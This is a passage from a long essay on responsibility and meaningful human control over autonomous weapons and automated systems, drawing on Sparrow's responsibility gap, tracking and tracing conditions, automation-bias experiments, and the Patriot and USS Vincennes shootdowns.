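2. *The programmers are not answerable unless they were negligent.* They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle accepts the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
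3. *The commander is not answerable either.* Officers who order artillery fire answer for shells that land in the wrong place, and the same would apply to a weapon that was merely unreliable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it.
4. *Nor is the machine.* To hold someone responsible is to think that they could deserve punishment, and punishment involves suffering. If the machine later turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had wronged it. Sparrow saw no prospect of such a machine. If one existed, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.
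5. *It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.* An army could still insist that the officer answer for everything, but only by risking an unfair punishment.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. He thinks the weapons would be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

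He did not apply the argument to the weapons of 2007, which he thought were similar to other long-range weapons that can go astray. He also doubted that requiring human approval would solve the problem for long, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can attack the communication links. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer to classify aircraft as hostile.

### Denying the gap

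The step about the commander is the easiest to attack. The philosopher Seumas Miller (not the army lawyer Matthew Miller) does so in a 2025 article on lethal autonomous weapons. He holds politicians and commanders morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows if they used a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. This resembles the test for command responsibility. Even if an officer had no control over the particular attack, the officer did control the decision to release an unpredictable weapon. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise argues that the military chain of command provides the answer Sparrow could not find.

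Other critics attack different steps. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim that nobody, not even the machine, could appropriately be punished. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that arguments like Sparrow's rest on an incoherent assumption, and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. It seems odd that a machine could be independent enough to relieve everyone else of responsibility without being able to bear any itself. Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to argue that this is possible, but the comparison can also be used against him, because commanders who send children into battle are surely to blame for doing so, even if they cannot foresee whom the children will kill.

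The case is harder if engineers tested the weapon thoroughly, the commander had good reason to trust it, and it still bombed the surrendering soldiers. Nobody was reckless, so Miller's reply leaves nobody to blame. Sparrow accepts that even a just war includes some accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. The dispute therefore depends partly on how often a carefully tested weapon would do something that nobody could have foreseen, which is a factual question that philosophers cannot settle.

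### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, take the gap seriously but try to specify how people could avoid it. They start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, on which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting out of a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

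The *tracking* condition is that the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however much software or machinery separates a person from the result. To do this, it has to get the relevant facts right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this requirement with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If a weapon needs to detect children near a target, two statements must be true of it:

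- If children were present, it would report them.
- If children were not present, it would not report them.

Both must hold across a wide range of situations, not just the one that occurs. A program can therefore give correct answers for a long time and still fail the test. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Oko had a similar flaw in 1983, because it could not reliably distinguish a missile's exhaust from sunlight on clouds. The system must also act on the facts in the right way. If the presence of children gives the people in charge a reason to call off the attack, the weapon's behaviour must change accordingly.

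The *tracing* condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system meets two requirements:

- This person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

It matters that one person both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both requirements, which results in a responsibility gap.

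Neither condition requires a person to be at the controls when the system acts. This gives some support to Roorda's view that good planning can keep an autonomous weapon under control. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven criticise him for assuming that commanders who follow today's procedures will understand the weapon well enough.

Control in this sense can also serve bad ends. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues for the stricter requirement that a system track *normative* reasons, roughly those that really count in favour of an action. The commander's weapon might then not be under meaningful control, which would be awkward for a theory of responsibility, since the commander is plainly to blame.

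### From the driver to the regulator

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons the system should respond to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what a system does. For a car, the closest reasons are the driver's intentions to brake or steer, followed by plans, such as getting home safely, and then by traffic laws and a society's values. Drivers typically supply the closer reasons, while designers, policymakers and regulators supply more distant ones. A single movement of the car can serve several reasons at once, as when a right turn carries out the driver's intention to leave the motorway, advances a plan to go home, and follows a rule about which lane to use.

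SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, applies the scale to automated cars. It places legislation and the rules on where and when the car may drive itself far from the car's operation. A software update that makes the car slower and more cautious is closer, and it guides the components that designers and programmers build into the control system. A builder can therefore be closer to a car's behaviour than a regulator, though usually not as close as a driver who is braking.

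Distance on this scale does not measure how much control someone has. A regulator who bans a feature may affect every car on the road, while a driver affects only one. The scale is useful because it makes engineers consider whether a system responds to both the regulator and the driver.

### Both conditions applied to one car

In 2016, a Tesla Model S with its "Autopilot" switched on failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and hit it, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot could steer and control speed in some conditions, but the driver had to stay alert and ready to take over at any moment. Tesla argued that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities and that the driver had ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

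Mecacci and Santoni de Sio repeat an earlier analysis of tracing, which found the driver's position doubtful. He may not have understood the car's limits, or his own limits in supervising a machine that did most of the driving. The name "Autopilot" and a lack of training may have made this worse. A manufacturer may know the limits very well but use its terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the driver. If so, the party that understood the limits was not the one that accepted responsibility.

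Whether the car tracked the driver's reasons depends on which reasons one considers. It responded well to his immediate reasons, because it would have slowed if he had braked. It failed to respond to his more distant wish to arrive alive, because its sensors missed the lorry and the system did not detect that he could no longer step in. A system designed to track that wish could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings.

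This explains why a working brake pedal was not enough for meaningful control. The verdict on tracing is less certain. The condition requires only that someone be *in a position* to understand that others will hold them to account, and a manufacturer that knows its system's limits is surely in that position, whatever its terms and conditions say. Tesla may therefore have met the condition as literally worded. There is a responsibility gap only if the condition requires people to feel responsible, as some of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples suggest. But a company should not be able to create such a gap by declining to feel responsible.

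### Four properties for engineers

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates the two philosophical conditions into four properties that a design team can work on, because engineers cannot build a car directly from the conditions. One of its examples is a hiring system that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a passing score, and neither the employer nor the applicants learn how the system calculates the scores.

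1. *An explicit moral domain.* Designers state where the system can work and also where it ought to, and keep it within those limits. In hiring, they would have to weigh the employer's wish to reduce discrimination against the applicants' wish to decide how they present themselves.
2. *Compatible pictures of the task.* The people and the software need matching representations of the task, the situation and each other's limits. An employer and a program that mean different things by "creativity" will select the wrong people without either seeming to malfunction.
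3. *Enough ability and authority.* A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A manager who merely signs off on the program's list has the authority to reject it but lacks the ability to judge it.
4. *Explicit links to human decisions.* People who make morally important decisions should know, when they make them, that they are responsible for the results. Afterwards, anyone investigating an outcome should be able to identify the decisions behind it, which requires a log. If the system rejects a good applicant, for example, the log should show who set the passing score.

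The third property is the most useful for comparing the four answers because it explains what goes wrong when an organisation gives someone a title without the means to act on it. Michael Teal had more authority than ability when he approved the redesign of MCAS at Boeing, because he did not know that the software relied on one sensor. In Elish's moral crumple zone, a person's responsibility exceeds both their authority and their ability.

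Some researchers have also tried to measure shares of control. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a "cascade model" for automated driving. The model breaks the system down into the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment, evaluates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, and produces a score for the whole system. Engineers could use such scores to compare two designs, or to identify a proposed system in which nobody would have much control. The scores don't show who *ought* to have control, and their reliability depends on the judgements used to produce them.

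### Developers, commanders and operators

Lena Trabucco, who had earlier divided control over a weapon into stages, examined the people at each stage in three articles for *International Law Studies*. Her summary of them, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Just Security, 2025), describes human control as a series of judgements made by three groups throughout a weapon's life.

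Developers choose the learning method, collect and clean the training data, and design what the operator sees. A weapon trained on unrepresentative data may systematically misidentify targets, making it harder to meet the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, and Trabucco argues that they cannot do so without examining its design. She therefore wants lawyers involved from the start.

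Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and can restrict it to an area, a period or certain kinds of target. They also oversee training, updates and tests in the field. They never know exactly how the weapon will perform. They need to understand the risks thoroughly, but they don't need to be programmers, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bomb. Trabucco thinks the limits they set can matter more than a last-minute intervention.

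*Operators* guide the weapon, observe it and stop an attack that is going wrong. Trabucco concludes that "in some ways" they have the least control of the three groups, although public debate tends to treat them as the main safeguard. They work within choices other people have already made, often at speeds that suit the machine better than a person. She still considers them essential, because only they can respond to what the weapon is doing at the time.

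Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, reaches a similar conclusion about the pilot in Ekelhof's bombing mission. He combines her account of military planning with the tracking and tracing conditions, because we can learn little about how a weapon will behave from planning alone, or about where an army will send it from design alone.

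Trabucco's ranking is plausible for fast weapons, but it comes from a legal and conceptual analysis, not from measurements of anyone's control. The ranking would fit other systems less well. The crew of Qantas flight 72, for example, had more control over the landing than anyone else.

### Can shared control bind anyone?

Sharing control among everyone may leave no one bound by it, because each person can do an acceptable job and count on somebody else to catch what is missing. Many of the AI engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed thought this way. Saying that the organisation is in control doesn't help much, because everyone in it can still point to someone else. This problem applies to Umbrello's suggestion to ask how the military as a whole can have meaningful control over an air strike, and to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's view that a company or a state can control a system.

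Part of this worry comes from assuming that responsibility is divided among people, so that each of ten people gets a tenth. In an example from Seumas Miller, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies the video and confirms it, their commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller holds each of them responsible for their own contribution and also, jointly with the others, for the man's death. Adding another analyst to the crew would not make the operator any less responsible. This account works well for a crew with a common aim, but it is harder to apply to a programmer who wrote part of a weapon's software years earlier and never heard of the mission.

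A more practical reply is to assign each judgement to a particular person at a particular stage. Trabucco wants states to specify who should exercise judgement, where and when, instead of giving vague assurances of human control. Miller adds that institutions can close gaps by redesigning their roles, since a new role can create duties that nobody had before. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check, or have someone check for them, whether a system will let them do what they ought to do before they use it. Designers have a duty to make this check reasonably easy.

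In Sparrow's example, a named engineer could be accountable for testing whether the aircraft recognises surrender and for reporting the results. A named commander could be accountable for sending it to a place where soldiers might surrender, and a named operator for watching the attack and calling it off. If the aircraft then bombed the column, investigators could examine each of these judgements. They would also know who should have tested whether it recognises surrender if nobody had.

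Assigning duties this way would make responsibility gaps rarer, but it has two weaknesses. First, an army could name an operator who has no time to intervene, which would still create a moral crumple zone. The third of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' properties guards against this, provided someone checks what the operator can actually do. Second, some failures arise between stages. An engineer may honestly test the aircraft in a desert, and a commander may rely on those results in a snowy forest. Both have done their assigned jobs, so someone must also be assigned to check that the tests fit the mission.

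## Can operators judge and stop a system in time?

Operators may have the right to stop a system but fail to notice its mistake or to act in time to prevent harm. Supporters of the operator view and the builder view disagree about how often this happens. Experiments can settle part of the disagreement, and two military disasters in which the crews made opposite mistakes provide some evidence on the rest.

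### A measure of influence

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure how much an operator contributes to what a system does. They call this quantity causal responsibility, to distinguish it from the duties that come with a job. Imagine an observer who knows everything the machine has detected and recommended, but not what the operator will do. If the observer can always predict the final action, the operator contributes nothing. Any uncertainty that remains comes from the operator, and the measure is that remainder as a share of the total:

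responsibility = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the final action and *Y* is the machine's output. H(*Z*) is the entropy of *Z*, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all possible actions, where *p* is the probability of each action. It equals 1 for two equally likely actions and 0 when the action is certain. H(*Z* | *Y*) is the average entropy that remains once the observer knows the machine's output.

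Suppose an alarm answers yes and no equally often, and an operator makes the final decision.

| What the operator does | Score |
|---|---|
| Always obeys the alarm | 0 |
| Reverses it at random one time in ten | about 0.47 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

The operator who reverses one answer in ten still decides yes and no equally often, so H(*Z*) is 1. An observer who knows the alarm's answer can predict the operator's decision nine times in ten, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47.

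This operator has a lot of influence and uses it badly. If the alarm is right 90 per cent of the time, the random reversals lower that to 82 per cent. The measure therefore captures influence, not good judgement. It also gives little weight to rare interventions. An operator who reverses the same alarm once in 10,000 cases scores about 0.0015, even if that one reversal prevents a disaster. An operator who checks every answer carefully and finds no mistakes scores zero, as does one who checks nothing.

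Douer and Meyer used the measure to calculate how much influence an ideal operator *should* have. In their example, a weapon classifies objects as targets or non-targets and a person decides whether to attack. Once the weapon is more than twice as good as the person at telling them apart, the ideal operator's share of the influence drops below 20 per cent. The share rises again if the designers and the operator disagree about which mistakes are worse, because even a very accurate machine may recommend actions the operator doesn't want. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading.

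This supports the builder view, but the model leaves out time and assumes stable conditions. It gives the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and to one who can only veto it, although a veto is much less useful when the weapon fires within seconds.

### Students who overruled a better machine

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, then compared the ideal operator with real people. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory quality inspectors, deciding whether a rectangle on a screen stood for a good or a defective item. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so the students couldn't be sure. A red or green square showed how a machine had classified the item. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting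 a defective one.

The researchers made the task harder for half of the students by making the lengths overlap more. Every student judged 100 items with a machine that was right 69 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right 87 per cent of the time. The first 50 items with each machine were practice.

| Student's task | Machine's accuracy | Ideal influence | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|
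| Hard | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | 87% | 47% | 60% |

Three of the four results are fairly close to the ideal. The exception is the group with the hard task and the good machine, whose members overruled the machine far too often. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and obey the coloured square. Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability. Another 30 students repeated this condition and had a measured influence of 43 per cent, so the result is probably not a fluke.

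Those 30 students also used a machine that was just as good at telling the items apart but was strongly biased against missing defects, so it flagged 65 per cent of the good items. They relied on it much less, and their influence rose to 85 per cent, when the ideal was 73 per cent. People can evidently adjust to a machine that raises too many false alarms, at least when they learn the right answer after every item, as these students did.

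### Accepting wrong advice

Most research on operators concerns the opposite mistake, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on software that helps pathologists, credits the concept to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early research in aviation and monitoring tasks found that people overlooked problems an automated system had failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. These systems did not use AI, so the bias is much older than today's models.

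A wrong answer alone does not prove automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake without the machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter test, in which participants judge a case alone before seeing the advice. The researchers count how often wrong advice makes someone abandon a correct judgement. Evidence conflicts on whether time pressure makes this more common, and the effect may depend on the task.

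The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Builders decide how much work a correction takes, so the first result gives some support to the view that they control a system in use, even though the operator makes the final choice.

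In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight corrects a biased AI. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an online experiment. The participants chose which applicants to hire or lend to, with recommendations from a system that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory.

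Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. The centre's own staff have described the result differently. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI, while the EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they followed fair and unfair advice equally. The 55 per cent figure fits both descriptions, because how much the advice influenced the professionals depends on how often they would have chosen the same applicants without it.

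These professionals often departed from the recommendations, so they would probably score well above zero on Douer and Meyer's measure, but they did not reject the biased advice more often than the fair advice. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and a single recommendation to hire one qualified person over another may look reasonable. Someone who reviews cases one at a time may never see the pattern, but a manager or builder with the full record could measure it.

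HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment with a similar aim. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five had equal credentials. They chose first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions from an AI, which the researchers simulated to control exactly how biased it was. The participants' choices tended to mirror the bias.

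Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. The same article gives examples of successful oversight, including child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's errors.

Expertise may explain some of these differences. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more if they work fast and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. A few studies of experts doing familiar work did find the bias, but it was much weaker.

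The evidence comes from a small collection of studies, and expertise doesn't guarantee that operators will judge a system correctly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also cites judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool but gradually returned to their old habits. This suggests that a short experiment can miss how people will respond to a system after a year.

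### Patriot crews in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its main job in Iraq was to intercept ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot batteries engaged all nine, and none caused damage or loss of life.

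The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the pilot began to descend, Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew checked for the coded radio reply that identifies friendly aircraft and received none. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

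A British board of inquiry found many contributory factors, most of which originated outside the crew's cabin:

- The programmed description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world. The board thought it should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler kind of identification.
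- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them.
- The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The board also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. The crew could therefore probably have prevented the accident by waiting, but their training discouraged it.

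The second shootdown is stranger because it followed an attempt to give people more control. John Hawley describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and investigated both accidents. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready.

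Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to find, the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

That officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The commanders had added a human decision, but in automatic mode the order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. Hawley blames an automatic mode that was almost all-or-nothing and gave operators few points to influence an engagement. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US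 Central Command found no negligence by the crew in the Tornado case.

The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, but the 2003 Iraq war involved about 41,000 allied flights and only nine missile engagements. Patriot wrongly shot down only about one allied flight in 20,000. Because there were so few real missiles, however, two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A crew that knew only how rarely the system misclassified an aircraft would have trusted each alarm far too much.

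Hawley had warned of this in a 1992 paper on how people fail as supervisors of automated systems, written after the Army had used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the first Gulf War. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. Hawley quotes a general who described the job of supervising such a system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He now doubts that anyone can do it reliably, a view close to Bainbridge's.

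### The USS *Vincennes* in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The data from the ship's Aegis system, which tracks many aircraft and ships at once and displays them to the crew, were correct. Aegis does not identify types of aircraft, so people have to make that decision.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments from his superiors. His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, second by second. All the investigators were American officers, and they had no access to the aircraft's flight recorder. But the tapes contradict the crew, which makes the tapes more convincing than an account based only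 on the Navy's own witnesses.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The events followed quickly:

1. A sailor selected the new track and checked its identification signal. He picked up a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and announced an F-14. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. The receiver, however, did not follow a selected aircraft automatically, and the sailor left it aimed at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. He probably received a signal from a military aircraft on the ground.
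2. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. One officer stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement.
3. Rogers had considered firing at 20 nautical miles, but he held off.
4. At around 15 miles, the petty officer who relayed tactical information began to report that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. By the end he was shouting. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily through 12,000 feet.
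5. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed on these reports without looking at the console in front of him, which displayed the correct altitude.
6. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. Afterwards the ship's crew reported to headquarters that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending.

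Fogarty consulted Navy medical specialists about how several people could misread a number in the same direction. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously changes the evidence to fit that belief. The petty officer was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and attacking aircraft descend. Three others supported his account but may not have reached it independently.

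Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive. The aircraft had left a military airfield during a battle, was heading straight for the ship and was ignoring warnings, and it could have attacked from its true altitude. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his system's data. Crowe is right that the altitude would not have proved the aircraft harmless. But a correct report that it was climbing would have undermined the theory that everyone around Rogers had accepted, and he had already shown he was willing to wait.

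Crew members on another American ship, the frigate *Sides*, read the same flight's altitude as about 11,000 feet, and their captain judged that the aircraft was no threat. The captain's decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for the *Sides*, but the crew's reading shows that the correct altitude was available to operators who checked.

Design also contributed. The large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers could not show altitude as it changed, so they had to look at a small display or listen to someone else. The receiver that had to be moved by hand probably caused the mistake about the F-14. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed but recommended redesigning its displays so that the captain could pick out crucial information. The defence secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological tests for operators, according to the Los Angeles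 Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### Opposite mistakes

| | Patriot, 2003 | *Vincennes*, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine showed | Missiles, where there were an aircraft and a false track | An aircraft that was climbing |
| What the operators did | Accepted the computer's classification | Reported that the aircraft was descending |
| Time available | About a minute for the Tornado | Under four minutes for the captain |
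| What would have helped | More doubt, and a second source of information | A look at the altitude display |
| Part played by design | An overbroad definition of a missile, and a nearly all-or-nothing automatic mode | No changing altitude on the main screens, and a receiver that had to be moved by hand |

Telling operators to trust the machine less would have helped the Patriot crews but made the mistake on the *Vincennes* more likely, and neither crew could know at the time which kind of mistake it was about to make.

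The two cases also show why influence can differ from control. The Patriot crews had little influence because they had learned to accept the computer's answer, while the crew of the *Vincennes* had a great deal because they replaced the system's data with their own belief, and the result was worse. The *Vincennes* case supports the operator view in that people made the decisive choice, but it is a poor argument for relying on operators as a safeguard.

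Lack of time is only a partial explanation. A glance at a console takes a second or two, and the Tornado's crew would probably have survived if the battery had used more of the minute it had. Time limited the officer more in the F-18 case, because he did not realise that he was making a decision.

### When operators improve outcomes

Even a fairly skilled operator can make a good system worse. Suppose a machine is wrong in 1 per cent of 10,000 cases, or 100 times. An operator catches 80 of those mistakes but also overrules 2 per cent of the machine's correct answers, which adds 198 new mistakes and raises the total from 100 to 218. This operator reduces the total harm only if the mistakes caught would do, on average, more than about two and a half times as much harm as the mistakes added. That is plausible when the machine's mistake would kill someone and the operator's would cause a short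 delay, but less so when wrongly overruling the machine would let a ballistic missile through.

An operator is more likely to improve on a machine's judgment when they have information the machine lacks. Douer and Meyer likewise conclude from their model that people contribute significantly only when they add to or exceed what the machine can do. Petrov had a visual picture to compare with his computer's warning. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable information, though a call to headquarters might have provided some.

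Operators also need information in a form they can use under pressure. On the *Vincennes* the correct altitude reached the consoles but not the captain. Each person who relays a reading might report what they expected to see instead, so critical data should go directly to whoever decides.

Training has to include cases where the machine is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this for people who oversee AI, and Hawley recommends it for missile crews. He wants crews to accept that the system is fallible, learn from experience when they can trust it, and practice at length on difficult cases instead of doing rote drills. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot trainees to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

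Operators need permission to act on what they have learned. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overseers must know they may override the system, and that overriding it should not hurt their careers where managers measure how many cases they process. If clerks have to explain their decision every time they override the system but never when they accept its output, they will soon stop overriding it.

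Finally, the system should stay safe while the operator thinks. If a bank's software holds a loan application for an extra hour so that someone can review it carefully, the delay is unlikely to harm anyone. For an air-defence crew, both firing and waiting can kill. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific authorisation before any shot, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. The rule kept Patriot from shooting down more friendly aircraft by taking it out of action, and luckily Iraq fired no more missiles.

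Hawley accepts a high level of automation against a mass missile attack because the attack would overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot. In such cases, people make the useful decisions earlier, when they choose the mode, the area and what counts as a target. The view that operators control a system is therefore weakest for fast-moving events.

Like Bainbridge's remedies, almost all of these conditions depend on builders and managers. The important exception is that only the operator can check what the console shows. On the *Vincennes*, the console showed the correct altitude, but an officer with five years' experience on the ship did not look at it. Better screens would have made that mistake less likely.

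### Rare emergencies and laboratory tasks

Laboratory tasks are good at showing how people weigh a machine's advice when mistakes are common. In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, 40 per cent of the items were defective, and even the better machine was wrong about one time in eight. The 60 students judged 12,000 items altogether. If the machine had been wrong as rarely as Patriot was about friendly flights in 2003, the whole group would on average have met fewer than one mistake.

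To observe how people respond to a machine's errors, researchers need many errors, but participants who see many errors learn to expect them. The most dangerous situation is a machine that has been right for months, and an hour-long experiment cannot reproduce the trust that builds up in that time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines a milder case, in which people judge answers with help from an AI that they know is correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Even then, giving them useful assistance was difficult.

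Fatigue and fear were also missing from Douer and Meyer's sessions, which they deliberately kept short so that tiredness would not affect the results. That is sensible for testing a model, but it leaves out the boredom that Hawley considers central. Their students played for points and a chance at a prize of about $29. Each worked alone and learned after every item whether the answer was right. The crew of the *Vincennes* worked in a noisy room during a gun battle, influenced one another, and learned of their mistake only after they had shot down the aircraft.

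It is hard to tell whether laboratory results understate or overstate how well real operators perform. Online workers with no stake in a task probably check less carefully than a professional would. But a participant who knows that an experiment is about judging a machine is probably more alert than an officer at the end of a quiet night shift.

Hawley reports that crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 in realistic tests of later Patriot software, particularly when an exercise departed from its script and they met a situation they had never trained for. They made these mistakes even though they knew no real aircraft would be lost.

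## Who knows how the system can fail?

An operator with plenty of time can still fail to stop a system if nobody has explained what is wrong with it. Often someone else knows. An engineer may have seen the fault in a test, or a user in another country may have reported it, but they can't reach the controls, and the operator never hears from them. Nobody then has meaningful control, although together they have everything they need to prevent the harm. At Boeing, for example, the result of the slow simulator test never reached the managers who could have ordered a redesign, and the maker of the Therac-25 needed a hospital's staff to explain how to trigger the fault.

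Three cases show in more detail where such knowledge stops being passed on: a missile battery in Saudi Arabia, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania and an American strike on a school in Iran.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the first Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot missile battery was guarding the nearby air base but did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

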